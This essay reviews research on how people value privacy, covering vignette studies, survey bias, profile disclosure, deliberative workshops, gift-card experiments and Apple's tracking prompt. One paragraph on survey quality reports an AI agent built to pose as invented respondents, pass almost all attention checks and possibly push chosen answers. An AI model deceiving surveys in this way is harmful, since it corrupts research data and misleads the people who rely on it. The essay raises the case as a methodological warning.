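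*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critical essay, describes contextual integrity as a dominant theory of privacy, if not the dominant one, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. Critics object that the theory favours existing norms over new practices that might be better, and gives little guidance on whose norms should count when people disagree. It is also hard to apply to inferences. The norms for telling a shop your income are fairly clear, but there may be no settled norm for a shop that estimates it from your groceries.

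Researchers test the theory with vignettes, short descriptions of a data flow in which a computer picks each detail at random. One person might rate a shop using her location to suggest nearby offers, and then an advertising company using her purchases to build a profile. A simple model of the rating that person $i$ gives to vignette $j$ is

$$R_{ij} = a_i + b_{\text{data}} + b_{\text{recipient}} + b_{\text{use}} + e_{ij},$$

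where $a_i$ is her general tendency to rate things favourably, each $b$ is the effect of one detail, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. If Westin was right that people differ mainly in their general attitude to privacy, the $a_i$ should vary a great deal and the effects of context should be small. If contextual integrity is right, the effects of context should be large.

For *Measuring Privacy* (2016), Martin and Nissenbaum repeated the main parts of Westin's surveys and of surveys that ask people how sensitive various kinds of information are. They then asked 569 people to rate how well vignettes met their privacy expectations, varying who received the information and what the recipient did with it. Both factors strongly affected the ratings, even for information usually considered sensitive. Westin's three categories of people mattered little by comparison, and people in all three largely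 agreed on what counted as a violation. Even people in the "unconcerned" category rated the vignettes, on average, as failing to meet their expectations.

The average rating depends on which vignettes the researchers wrote, just as the acceptability gap depends on which items a questionnaire includes. A set with more harmless uses might have satisfied the unconcerned group. The groups' agreement about violations is more informative, because all of them rated the same kinds of vignette. It also fits Woodruff and colleagues' finding that Westin's labels barely predicted what people said they would disclose.

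Regulators often rely on notice and choice because they assume that people want different things. Martin and Nissenbaum concluded that if consumers mostly agree that certain uses are wrong, rules against those uses may serve them better than asking each person to choose. Agreement in ratings doesn't prove that people would make the same choice when refusing means giving something up, but it weakens the case for focusing mainly on their differences.

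The word "expectations" can mean what people predict or what they think should happen. A resigned shopper may expect a company to sell her data while believing that it should not. Colnago, Cranor and colleagues distinguished privacy expectations from attitudes, preferences, concerns, decisions and behaviour, and examined whether survey participants understand the statements in privacy questionnaires as researchers intend. If respondents in a vignette study read "expectations" as predictions, their answers would make disliked practices look more acceptable than they are.

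Other vignette studies have used different rating scales. *Measuring Americans’ Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data*, by Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton, asked American Facebook users about their comfort. Comfort depended on the researcher's field, the type of content, the purpose and whether people were aware of the data collection. Awareness matters for personalisation because companies collect much of the data without customers noticing. Survey respondents who assume that data is collected openly may therefore be approving of a practice that differs from what companies often do.

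The method needs many ratings. Martin surveyed mobile phone users in four rounds in 2013 and 2014, collecting 77,480 ratings from 1,915 people, or about 40 each. Rating 40 similar descriptions is tiring and draws attention to the details that change, so people may weigh the recipient more heavily in a survey than they would when installing an app. Opinions may also differ by country and over time. *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit* (Gerdon, 2024) addressed this with a vignette experiment in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, conducted in December 2022 and May 2023.

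### Stating the cost in innocent passengers

Most comfort questions mention a benefit but not a drawback. A Finnish survey on automated screening of travellers mentioned both. Under European law, airlines must send passenger records, including payment details, to the authorities, who automatically compare them with police databases and with patterns they associate with crime. Because very few passengers are criminals, nearly everyone such a system flags is innocent. By one estimate, a system with 99.9% accuracy would wrongly flag 500,000 people a year in the European Union. The authorities keep the actual figures secret.

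For *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) surveyed 1,550 Finnish adults from a market research panel in April 2023. They randomly assigned each person to read about air or sea travel. Respondents saw a "typical" result of screening 200 passengers, with 0 to 4 genuine threats and 1 to 30 false alarms, both numbers chosen at random. Police had stopped the genuine threats from boarding. The wrongly flagged passengers had boarded without learning that they had been flagged or that officers had then examined their personal information.

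Respondents then chose whether to favour catching criminals, even if this meant more false alarms and more violations of innocent people's privacy, or to favour innocent people's privacy, even if this meant fewer alerts about real threats. The researchers converted each answer into a range for the most false alarms the respondent would accept. For someone who had seen 10 false alarms, the range was 10 to 200 if they chose security and below 10 if they chose privacy. The researchers then estimated the typical limit from all the ranges.

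The typical respondent tolerated about 26 false alarms per 200 passengers for air travel and 22 for sea travel. A system with 99.9% accuracy would produce only one for every five 200-passenger flights, so the limit for air travel was roughly 130 times as high. Women's limits were about 29% higher than men's.

The difference between planes and ferries supports contextual integrity, since the technology and the consequences were the same for both. Respondents also found it more acceptable for police to look at the health records and credit history of flagged air passengers than of flagged ferry passengers. Wernick and colleagues suggest that air travellers are used to giving up privacy for security. If so, acceptance partly reflects what people are used to, which is the weakness critics see in the theory.

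The high tolerance is harder to interpret. The number of genuine threats had no detectable effect, so respondents were about as willing to favour security when the screening had caught nobody as when it had caught four people. This suggests that many were expressing a general priority rather than weighing the results they were shown. The exact limit also depends on the method. No one saw more than 30 false alarms, and the ranges for people who chose security ran up to all 200 passengers, so the data provide little evidence of where their tolerance would end.

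The harm in the scenario was also mild. Nobody missed a flight or found out about the search, and the police correctly cleared every innocent passenger. Respondents could easily have assumed that the wrongly flagged passengers would be other people. Only about 2% said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland, and Finns have unusually high trust in their police. The answers might be different in a country or community where people have more reason to expect to be wrongly flagged.

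Since every respondent was given a figure for false alarms, the survey cannot show whether that figure lowered acceptance. Testing this would require another random group who read about the screening with no mention of false alarms. The survey does show that a majority may accept a data practice after reading about a specific harm to others. However, passengers cannot refuse the screening, and approval of police searches for criminals is weak evidence of approval of a shop's search for customers.

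### Who is answering

Random assignment makes experimental groups comparable with each other but does not make them representative of the public. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* repeated Hill and Roberts's experiment in August 2025 and found that the size of agreement bias depended on who took part. With the same design, the bias averaged about 12 points on Lucid, the survey marketplace used in the original, and 5 points on a panel with a better record for quality.

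Fourteen respondents in the original data had an education code of −3105, meaning "none of the above", which the analysis had treated as a real value. Once the researchers removed them, agreement bias appeared to be strongest among the most educated people, which contradicted decades of research. In the repeat, this result appeared again on Lucid but not on the better panel, which could check people's stated education against their stored profiles. The likely explanation is that some Lucid respondents claimed degrees they didn't have and clicked through the questions carelessly. The pattern was weaker but still present among those who passed every attention check (a trap question that catches people who aren't reading).

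Such respondents distort rare answers most. If a share $b$ of the sample is careless and a share $y$ of them say yes, while a share $p$ of everyone else says yes, the survey reports

$$(1-b)\,p + b\,y.$$

If 5% of respondents say yes to everything, a true figure of 50% rises only to 52.5%, but a true figure of 3% rises to almost 8%. Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 12% of adults under 30 in a survey of online volunteers claimed to hold a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. This error is most likely to distort findings about a small group of enthusiasts, such as the 8% of Accenture's respondents who would share medical details with retailers, and figures for small subgroups, particularly young people.

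AI has made the problem worse. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that took online surveys as an invented person and kept its answers consistent with that person's age, education and income. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Anyone paid to take surveys has a reason to use such an agent, and a company or campaign could instruct one to favour a particular answer. These respondents would look like ordinary people in the data, unlike the simulated users in PRISM-X, whom researchers created deliberately.

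Weighting doesn't fix this, because an agent can claim whatever age or region the survey is short of. The direction of the error is also unpredictable. An agent without special instructions would probably give plausible, middling answers, which could make the public look more moderate about data than it is. Random selection helps somewhat because nobody can volunteer for the sample or join it repeatedly, but it can't stop an invited person from asking a chatbot to fill in the questionnaire.

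### Rewriting a comfort question

A supermarket might ask customers whether they agree with the statement "I am comfortable with supermarkets using my data to improve my shopping experience." This wording doesn't specify which data would be used, presents the use as an improvement and encourages people to agree. The questions below are more specific, but each added detail can shift the answers.

| What the question adds | Wording | Possible bias |
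|---|---|---|
| The data | How acceptable or unacceptable is it for your main supermarket to keep a list of everything you buy there? | "Everything" may sound like a warning |
| The recipient | ... and to let an advertising company use the list? | People may react to advertising, not to the sharing |
| The benefit | ... in order to choose discounts for you? | Gives a reason to say yes and none to say no |
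| The alternative | Would you rather have discounts chosen from this list, or the same discounts as everyone else and no list? | Makes refusal look easier than it is |
| The price | If the discounts chosen from the list saved you £2 a week more, which would you choose? | Suggests what the data is worth |

Survey questions should describe the company's actual data practices. If a supermarket also buys estimates of its customers' affluence, a question that mentions only purchases will overstate approval of what it does. People may also answer more favourably when a question names a familiar recipient of the data than when it describes the recipient in general terms, as they tended to when Woodruff and colleagues reworded Westin's statements. To test this, researchers could name the real recipient for one random group and describe it for another.

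The survey can still mention the discounts, because people think about them when deciding whether to carry a loyalty card. A question that left them out would be as artificial as one that left out the data. A random half of the sample could see a question that mentions the discounts while the other half sees one that doesn't, and the supermarket should publish both figures. The difference would measure how much of the approval depends on the discounts.

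Adding an alternative turns a rating into a choice, which tests the tradeoff claim more directly, but the alternative has to be one that people actually have. If the supermarket charges people without a loyalty card more, the question should offer a choice between discounts with a list and higher prices without one. More people would probably choose the list on those terms, but their choice would be weaker evidence that they approve of it.

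Using a single price is risky because respondents have no obvious standard for what their shopping list is worth. Showing different people a saving of £1, £2, £5 or £10 would test whether the amount matters. If the share choosing the list rises steadily with the saving, people are at least responding to the terms, as the tradeoff claim predicts. If it stays flat, as the Finnish answers did when the number of genuine threats changed, they may be expressing a general feeling about supermarkets. Nobody receives the money, so the answers are still stated preferences.

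The vignette method can test several optional details in a question with fewer people than comparing every version separately. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 770 people per version, and three optional details make eight possible versions, which would require more than 6,000 people. In the vignette method, chance decides independently whether each person sees each detail, so about half the sample sees the benefit, for example, and half does not, whatever else the question includes. About 1,540 people are then enough to estimate the average effect of each of the three details, though not how they affect one another.

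To find out whether a favourable answer is an endorsement, the survey would also have to ask whether people already knew about the list and whether they thought they could stop the supermarket from keeping it. These questions belong at the end because they could act as warnings, like the Google researchers' instructions.

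## Studies that show people how they are profiled

Questions at the end of a survey can show who already knew about a data practice, but not what everyone else would think if they knew. To find out, researchers show people a profile or explain how profiling works, then ask for their opinion. A favourable opinion given after this is better evidence of approval than one given without knowing about the practice.

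### A stranger's profile

Data brokers combine information about people from shops, websites and public records, and sell it. Rao, Schaub and Sadeh (2015) first interviewed eight graduate students for *What do they know about me?*. Most of the students had viewed their own profiles at BlueKai, a marketplace for such data. One profile had about 570 entries, including some 300 groceries and household goods that the student had bought in shops.

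The researchers then used entries like these to build a sample profile for a survey of 100 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. The profile described a mother with a household income of $75,000 to $99,000. It also listed a purchase of Vicks, an interest in the PlayStation 3, and codes for her health and her interests in religion and credit cards.

Before seeing the profile, 36 participants agreed that they liked personalised advertisements and 39 disagreed. Afterwards, 50 agreed that they now liked them less and 23 disagreed. Those 50 included 18 of the 36 who had liked the advertisements at the start. The other 32 had been neutral or opposed.

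The researchers didn't repeat the first question, so we can't tell whether the 18 turned against personalised advertising or just became less keen on it. The second statement mentioned only a decrease, and participants had just rated five statements that began "I am concerned". If agreement bias was as large as the 15 points Hill and Roberts found for political claims, the 50 should be about 43, and the 23 could be as high as 30. Even then, more people would have moved away from personalised advertising than denied doing so.

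The choice of profile may matter more. Rao and colleagues deliberately included the kinds of entries that had worried the students, and showed a mother's profile to a group that was four-fifths male. When they offered participants the chance to see their own profiles, 71 accepted and 51 described what they found. Of these, 23 reported errors, nine found an empty profile and only three called theirs accurate. Most of those with errors or an empty profile felt relieved. Participants had answered the question about liking before they saw their own profiles, so the 50 might have been lower if everyone had started with their own.

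### Facebook's list of interests

Pew Research Center avoided the problem of the sample profile by directing people to their own profiles. In *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, Hitlin and Rainie (2019) report on 963 American adults from a probability panel who logged in to Facebook in September 2018 and opened the page listing the categories the company had put them in for advertisers. The Berlin team took its figure on Facebook users who did not know about the list of their interests from this survey.

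Of these users, 88% found categories and 11% found none. Pew asked only the first group about the list, but its headline percentages are shares of all users, so each is slightly lower than it would be among those who were asked.

| Answer | All users | Users with categories |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know the list existed | 74% | 84% |
| Found it very or somewhat accurate | 59% | 67% |
| Found it not very or not at all accurate | 27% | 31% |
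| Very or somewhat comfortable with Facebook creating it | 36% | 41% |
| Not very or not at all comfortable | 51% | 58% |

Users knew more than the first row may suggest. In another Pew survey that year, 79% of American social media users thought it would be easy for the sites they used to work out their hobbies and interests. Many people therefore knew that Facebook could infer their interests, but not that it had recorded them in a form users could read. A Facebook spokesperson told Next TV that the company wanted people to understand its advertising settings, which would mean "better ads for people".

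The 58% measures what people think once they have seen the practice. It does not show that the list made anyone less comfortable, because Pew did not ask about comfort before people opened the page. The 41% who were comfortable come closer to endorsing the practice than most respondents in this field, because they were looking at the actual list and could have opted out of this kind of targeting. But only 6% were very comfortable, and Pew did not ask whether people knew they could opt out. The page also left out much of the process, such as the code on other companies' websites that reports visits back to Facebook.

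### Why errors relieve some people and upset others

Facebook users who considered their list inaccurate were more likely to be uncomfortable (78%) than those who considered it accurate (48%). *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) found a similar pattern when participants saw what AI inferred from their phone data. They were comfortable 66% of the time when the inferences were accurate and 27% when they were extremely inaccurate. This seems to contradict the relief that Rao and colleagues observed. One student they interviewed was unconcerned by a profile that wrongly described them as rich, but said "Now I am scared" after finding a correct entry for a medicine.

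The difference may depend on what people expect the profile to do. Most have never dealt with a data broker and want nothing from it, so an error means the tracking has failed. But people use Facebook and their phones, where an error could mean worse service or an insulting guess. Causation could also run the other way, if people who resent being listed judge the list more harshly.

Errors do not account for most of the discomfort with Facebook's list. Multiplying the percentages shows that about 32% of categorised users thought the list was accurate and were still uncomfortable, compared with about 24% who were uncomfortable and thought it was inaccurate. Better predictions might therefore reassure only some of the 24%.

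### What a chatbot could infer

A chatbot can draw conclusions about users that go well beyond its stored memories of what they have told it. Someone who asks for help writing a sick-leave email also gives clues about her job, her health and how she gets on with her manager. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users such conclusions, drawn from their own past conversations.

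The researchers' software extracted facts from each person's messages, then used a language model to draw inferences from those facts, with links to the messages. Participants browsed the results for about 15 minutes. They then rated six inferences that had caught their attention and up to six more that the software ranked as the most sensitive of the rest.

The 18 participants rated their comfort with the inferences at about 4 out of 5 on average, and reported more curiosity than distress. This is surprisingly favourable, since half of the inferences were included because they seemed sensitive. But 14 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman, reading an inference about how she had coped with caring for someone while studying, said, "So I've shared this much with... OpenAI."

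People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (an average comfort rating of 1.74) than with intrusive inferences they had expected (3.17). Ordinary comfort questions don't measure this reaction when respondents don't know what a system can infer.

Comfort also varied with who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 when the AI company would use it to improve future conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it to choose relevant advertisements, and 2.34 when outside tools would use it to act on the user's behalf. Each recipient was paired with a different use, so the results don't show which of the two affected comfort. The distinction between AI companies and advertisers is also becoming harder to apply, because OpenAI now shows advertisements based on the content of conversations.

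Some participants reasoned much as the tradeoff claim predicts. One judged that help with writing emails outweighed the intrusion on personal boundaries and felt comfortable because this had been a choice, but still called it a "violation". Across all the inferences, people tended to be comfortable with the ones they found useful.

Participants didn't rate their comfort before seeing the inferences, so this study doesn't measure a change either. They used chatbots heavily and rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5 on average. The researchers' software drew the inferences, and ChatGPT may not draw or keep the same ones.

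*Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (2021) found that people were less concerned about Google's data collection, and saw more benefit in it, after visiting My Activity, the page where Google shows users their own searches, videos and locations. The 153 participants answered questions before and after the visit. Google designed the page, which also lets users delete the records or stop their collection. The page lists what people did, which is likely to be less surprising than what a company has concluded about them.

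### Two days of discussion

People can see the result of data collection in a profile, but not how companies use it or what the alternatives are. In a public deliberation, organisers recruit a varied group of people, give them information and time to discuss it, and then ask them what should happen. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government advisory body, commissioned one on online targeting, by which it meant personalised advertising and recommendations.

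Ipsos MORI's *Public Attitudes Towards Online Targeting* (2020) reports on 147 people in seven places in Great Britain who met twice, three weeks apart, in summer 2019. Recruiters approached people face to face and used quotas for traits such as age, ethnicity, work and digital skills. They chose 87 participants to reflect the local adult population. The other 60 took part in separate sessions for young people, members of ethnic minorities, people in financial difficulty and people with experience of mental health problems. All received a cash payment, which helped include people who could not otherwise have afforded to come.

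The organisers recorded opinions before explaining anything. They asked groups to design an online service, and every group included some personalisation. Many participants recalled saving money through a targeted offer, and a common first reaction to the use of their data was that they had nothing to hide. Only six of the 137 participants who rated their earlier knowledge thought they had known a lot about targeting.

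Participants then saw a presentation on how targeting works, a demonstration in which the same website showed two users different content, and videos of experts who disagreed with each other. They discussed fictional case studies, with experts in the room to answer questions. Between the meetings, they tried to change their own privacy settings, and most had trouble even finding them.

All participants reported being shocked by the scale and sophistication of targeting, including those who considered themselves well informed. They had tended to overestimate what companies collect, for instance by assuming phones listen to conversations, and to underestimate what companies can infer from ordinary browsing. Most became more concerned as they learned more, but many still valued the service. By the end of the first day, the majority were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms, while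 smaller groups of about equal size were convinced one way or the other. Almost everyone wanted some change, including most of those who supported targeting.

| Concern | What participants generally favoured |
|---|---|
| Too little control | Simple settings that are easy to find and ideally work across services |
| Harm to vulnerable people | Safer default settings and offers of support, with careful checks on how companies identify them |
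| Extreme or misleading content | Recommending it less and marking how reliable it is |
| Political advertising | Telling people who is targeting them and why, and how other people's messages differ |
| Companies acting in their own interest | Government or a regulator able to inspect and enforce |

Many participants first wanted to ban false or extreme content, but changed their minds during discussion, when they considered who would define it and what legitimate material might disappear. Most were also willing to consider monitoring all users to find those at risk, such as people with addictions, if the process was open and people had consented. The CDEI later recommended regulating targeting systems, giving users more control, and creating powers to make platforms give independent researchers secure access to their data.

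Ipsos MORI also surveyed about 2,200 adults online the following winter. Of these, 67% found it acceptable for a shopping site to use information about customers to show them products they might like, but only 23% expected targeting to use characteristics that companies had inferred about people. If both figures hold for the same population, at least 44% of adults accepted the recommendations without expecting them to use inferences. Given what happened in the workshops, it would be risky to assume that these people approve of inference.

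### How much weight informed opinion deserves

People can only endorse a practice they understand, so there is a good case for giving more weight to the opinions of those who have learned how it works. This need not favour critics of data collection, because accurate information might reassure some of them. For example, someone might object to targeted advertising because she believes, perhaps wrongly, that her phone is listening to her.

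Organisers can influence participants' answers through their choice of information. Ipsos MORI acknowledges that its materials gave extra weight to seven topics of interest to the CDEI, including addictive products, commercial exploitation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Participants struggled to think of harms to society as a whole until they read the case studies. A group that included academics, consumer organisations and companies using targeting advised on the materials. This makes outright bias less likely, but even balanced materials on addiction draw participants' attention to it.

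The Google study suggests how much the choice of materials matters. People who read their own search history became less concerned, while many who read a broker's guesses about a stranger's health liked personalisation less, though both groups were better informed than before. Organisers could measure this influence by randomly giving groups different materials and having one group talk without any. If they don't, the materials should at least describe the actual practice, as survey questions should. Ordinary surveys also steer people, and they give people much less to argue with than two days of discussion.

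Apart from Pew's, these studies are also small. Even if Rao and colleagues had drawn their participants at random, the finding that half of the 36 supporters liked personalised advertising less would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way. The Ipsos MORI workshops were not designed to produce percentages. They are good evidence of the reasons people give and the conditions they set, but not of how many Britons would agree. Participants also heard one another's stories, which could easily have swayed their views. Six participants described relatives whose views on anorexia or conspiracy theories had become more extreme, partly, they believed, because of recommended content.

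These studies also do not show how long the effects last. Rao and colleagues asked about liking within minutes of showing the profile, and Monteiro and colleagues finished each session in about 90 minutes. The workshops ran over three weeks, but participants received new information at the second meeting, so we cannot tell whether the first day's concern would have faded by itself. Ipsos MORI re-interviewed only five participants that September.

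If the concern fades because people have forgotten what they learned, their earlier answers are the better guide to their informed opinion. But people who remember it, and have found over several months that the profiling does them no harm, may have good grounds for relaxing. A follow-up survey could distinguish the two groups by testing what people remember before asking how they feel.

Informed opinion is most useful for deciding what the rules should be. It is less useful for defending what a company already does, because the customers whose data it holds did not attend the workshop. Approval from well-informed people would suggest that those customers might approve too, but not that they already had. People who understand profiling may also be unable to refuse it in practice. One participant in Cardiff set a browser to reject all cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise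 visitors, and could then no longer log in to a social network.

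## What people choose when money or permission is at stake

The Cardiff participant lost access to a social network by rejecting cookies. Because survey respondents give up nothing by saying that privacy matters to them, many economists trust their answers less than what people do when a choice means giving up money, time or a service they use.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, quotes several defenders of the view that people's choices show how much they value privacy better than surveys do, before criticising it. The law professor James Cooper argues that surveys "tell us only that privacy, like most other things, has value". He says policymakers need to know how much people would give up for privacy, which people show when they trade data for something else. The economist Caleb Fuller adds that people demand more privacy when they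 don't have to consider what they would give up for it. A customer has more reason than a survey respondent to weigh that loss against the benefit, because she will live with the result.

Researchers call this kind of weighing the privacy calculus. According to the theory, people disclose something if they expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. If they weigh these with a fair idea of the consequences, their behaviour supports the tradeoff claim.

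People often behave as if they care little about privacy. In a German experiment that Solove describes, participants could buy a DVD from either of two online shops. Both asked for a name, a postal address and an email address. One shop was a euro cheaper but also asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked only for a year of birth and a favourite colour. Although 95% of participants said they were interested in protecting their personal information, nearly all chose the cheaper shop. *A review of approaches to the value of privacy* (2017) reports that when the prices were equal, the two shops sold almost equal quantities, even though buyers could then have protected their income details at no extra cost.

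Such mismatches between concern and behaviour have been known as the privacy paradox since 2007. In another study Solove cites, 87.5% of people highly concerned about the collection of details such as their name and address had signed up for a loyalty card under their real identity. In a third, people rated Gmail's automated scanning of emails 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% were willing to pay for a version without it, and half of that group would pay no more than $15 a year. Nobody had to pay, so the Gmail figures are stated preferences, like the answers about the hypothetical supermarket offer.

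### Two gift cards

*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) describes an experiment in which research assistants offered gift cards to women entering two clothing shops in a mall near Pittsburgh. The 349 participants each received a card for filling in a short decoy survey about spending. One card was worth $10, and nobody would link the holder's name to her purchases. The other was worth $12, but the researchers would link the two. Some women were given one card and could swap it for the other, while the rest chose between them.

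| Starting position | Ended with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Had the $10 card, could swap it for the $12 card | 37 of 71 (52%) |
| Chose freely, with the $10 card described first | 35 of 83 (42%) |
| Chose freely, with the $12 card described first | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| Had the $12 card, could swap it for the $10 card | 6 of 62 (10%) |

All these women had the same two options. In a fifth group, where the anonymous card was also worth more, 96% chose it, so participants evidently understood the cards. Swapping took almost no effort because both bins of cards were within reach.

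A shopper who keeps whichever card she starts with appears to value privacy much more if that card is the anonymous one, though she chooses between the same two outcomes either way. If she starts with the anonymous card, she turns down $2 for her data, so an economist would conclude that her willingness to accept, the lowest payment for which she would give up her anonymity, is at least $2. If she starts with the identified card, she declines to give up $2 for anonymity, so the economist would conclude that her willingness to pay for it is below $2.

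We can estimate how many shoppers were like her. Suppose that a share $a$ would take anonymity from either starting position, a share $m$ would take the extra money from either, and a share $k$ would keep what they had. Because chance decided who got which card, the two groups should contain these people in similar proportions. Then

$$a+k=52.1\%, \qquad a=9.7\%, \qquad m=100\%-52.1\%=47.9\%,$$

which makes $k$ 42.4%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. So roughly one shopper in ten wanted anonymity at that price whatever her starting position, nearly half wanted the money, and the rest went with the card they had.

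Acquisti and colleagues instead compared average valuations. They assumed that anonymity was worth $2 to everyone who ended up with the anonymous card and nothing to everyone else. The average was then $1.04 for women who started with that card and $0.19 for those who started with the other. The ratio is about 5.5, compared with an average of 2.9 in studies of ordinary private goods. This estimate is rough because the $2 cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the shares of each group who ended up with the anonymous card, 52.1% and 9.7%, and the smaller share represents six people. If nine had swapped instead, the ratio would have been about 3.6.

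*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the experiment the cleanest demonstration of why consent fails, because consent law assumes that people make stable, informed decisions. The calculation above supports a narrower conclusion, since more than half of the shoppers may have had a preference strong enough to stay the same if their starting position changed. Similarly, in a laboratory study described in *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets* (2021), 63% of participants showed consistent preferences when they traded privacy scenarios against each other.

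Some of the people who took the $12 card also came close to endorsing the data practice. They had read that the researchers would link their names to their purchases, they could have refused by giving up $2, and some said they didn't mind people knowing what they bought. But they were disclosing future purchases to researchers and could use cash for anything embarrassing. A shop that combines years of purchases with estimates from a data broker asks its customers to accept much more.

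Surveys show an even larger gap. In one by Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein, the median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep data private but would want $80 a month to give up that privacy. Winegar and Sunstein concluded that policymakers should give little or no attention to either figure. A company that wants to show that customers place a low value on privacy can ask what they would pay for it, while a campaigner can ask what they would charge to give it up. Most commercial services put customers in the position of the women with the $12 card. Tesco, for example, personalises offers unless the customer objects.

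### Small incentives and the order of a list

*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used the launch of a digital wallet for thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers first circulated the results in 2017. When they offered students a pizza for their friends' email addresses, the share who protected their friends' privacy fell sharply. The students had said they cared about privacy, but they gave up data easily for small rewards or convenience.

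The students' willingness to share their friends' addresses is good evidence that stated concern is a poor guide to what people will do. It is weaker evidence of how students valued their own privacy, because the addresses weren't their own. Some students may also have shared them because they trusted the university running the project.

The researchers also varied the order in which students saw the available wallets, and this affected which wallet they adopted, often contrary to their stated privacy preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made them more willing to give up data. Students carefully comparing privacy with convenience should have ignored both. These results therefore count against the privacy calculus as well as against surveys, because a choice that depends on the order of a list is a poor guide to what the person wants.

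Giving the students more information about the trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to their stated preferences, but most participants in the workshops on online targeting became more concerned as they learned more. These findings are compatible because the workshop participants had two days to think and did not have to give anything up.

### Dislike of disclosure and fear of the consequences

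People can have two reasons to withhold data. They may dislike disclosure itself, as someone might dislike a stranger reading her diary even if nothing came of it. Or they may expect a bad result, such as a higher price. Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, which the journal *Marketing Science* published in 2022, calls the first an intrinsic preference and the second an instrumental one. In a simplified form of Lin's model, a person shares her data if

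$$P>c+L,$$

where $P$ is the payment, $c$ is the value she puts on not disclosing, and $L$ is the loss she expects from the way the firm will use the data. If she expects to gain, $L$ is negative.

Suppose a shopper's $c$ is $1.50 and she expects $2 worth of better offers, so $L$ is −$2. She will share the data without payment, though she still dislikes disclosing it. If she learns that the shop will instead use the data to charge her $1 more, she will want over $2.50. Her original choice shows only that the gain she expected outweighed her dislike, not that she had no objection or would accept another use.

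To measure the two preferences separately, Lin first asked American survey participants for details such as their income, age and number of children. Lin then told them that a smartwatch company (invented for the study) wanted those details, and asked them to tick the ones they were willing to share. In one version, each item shared raised the chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point, whatever the answer was, so refusals should mostly reflect intrinsic preferences. In the other version, the chance also depended on whether the data made the participant look like a likely customer, meaning someone with a high income who planned to buy a digital device. The final sample was 2,583 people.

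When participants had to opt in and were offered no payment, half shared their gender, 36% their income and 29% the number of children they had. A payment worth about 33 cents per item raised these figures to 70%, 56% and 53%. Small payments changed many decisions, as Cooper would expect, but people differed greatly in how much they valued privacy for its own sake. The average value ranged from $0.14 to $2.37 depending on the item, while the minimum among the most protective 5% of people ranged from $2.19 to $5.08. Lin estimated that a firm might have to pay as much as $29.72 per person to get complete, representative demographic data. A firm that offers the average price will get data mostly from the people who care least about privacy, and could easily mistake them for its typical customers.

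Wealthier and better-educated participants tended to have stronger intrinsic preferences for privacy. In the second version, revealing a high income would have increased a participant's reward, yet many high earners withheld theirs because they disliked disclosing it. This suggests that people who withhold data do not always have something to hide.

The experiment also gives the tradeoff claim some support. Participants' expectations of how sharing would affect their reward roughly matched the actual rules. But the arrangement was much simpler than a typical loyalty scheme, because the company had a single use for the data and explained it in plain language. Participants also belonged to a survey panel and had already given the same details to a university, so they may have been more willing to share than other people.

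### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites for advertising. Before then, apps could track anyone who had not opted out. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining App Tracking Transparency*, reports that the share of American iPhone users whom advertisers could track fell from 72.6% to 17.9%.

The app analytics company Adjust reports a much higher permission rate, 35% worldwide in the second quarter of 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Adjust Report* puts it at 38% in the first quarter of 2026. Adjust's rate is higher mainly because it counts only people who saw the prompt, and many never do. AppsFlyer, another analytics company, classes 15% of users as restricted. It estimates that 10–12% of all users have switched off tracking requests for every app, and the rest of the restricted group includes children.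 Some apps don't ask at all. According to App Developer Magazine's *ATT user opt in insights from AppsFlyer*, 84% of gaming app developers and 68% of other developers had added the prompt by about its third anniversary.

The table applies these figures to 100 users of a typical app, assuming that 70% of apps ask and that 38% of people who see the prompt agree.

| What happened | Users |
|---|---|
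| Agreed to tracking | 23 |
| Refused at the prompt | 37 |
| Had switched off all requests | 11 |
| Restricted for another reason, such as age | 4 |
| Used an app that did not ask | 25 |

The figures come from different years and countries, so the table is only an illustration. But it shows how a 38% permission rate can leave advertisers allowed to track only about 23% of users, which is fairly close to Rijo's 17.9%. The other 77% did not all refuse, since in this example 48 people refused and 29 had no chance to agree. Another complication is that *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* measures the effect of the change as a share of advertising traffic, which gives more weight to people who use their phones a lot.

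The large drop from 72.6% resembles the gift card result. Most people were trackable when tracking was the default, but few were once they had to opt in. The earlier figure was therefore poor evidence that Americans approved of tracking.

About six in ten people who answer the prompt refuse, which takes one tap. Refusing is also a revealed preference, so anyone who treats the popularity of loyalty cards as evidence that people accept monitoring should count these refusals as evidence that many do not. The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar, whom Solove quotes, described people who are fussy about privacy as the "ticklish few", who can change their settings, but they are a majority of those who answer when the setting appears on the screen.

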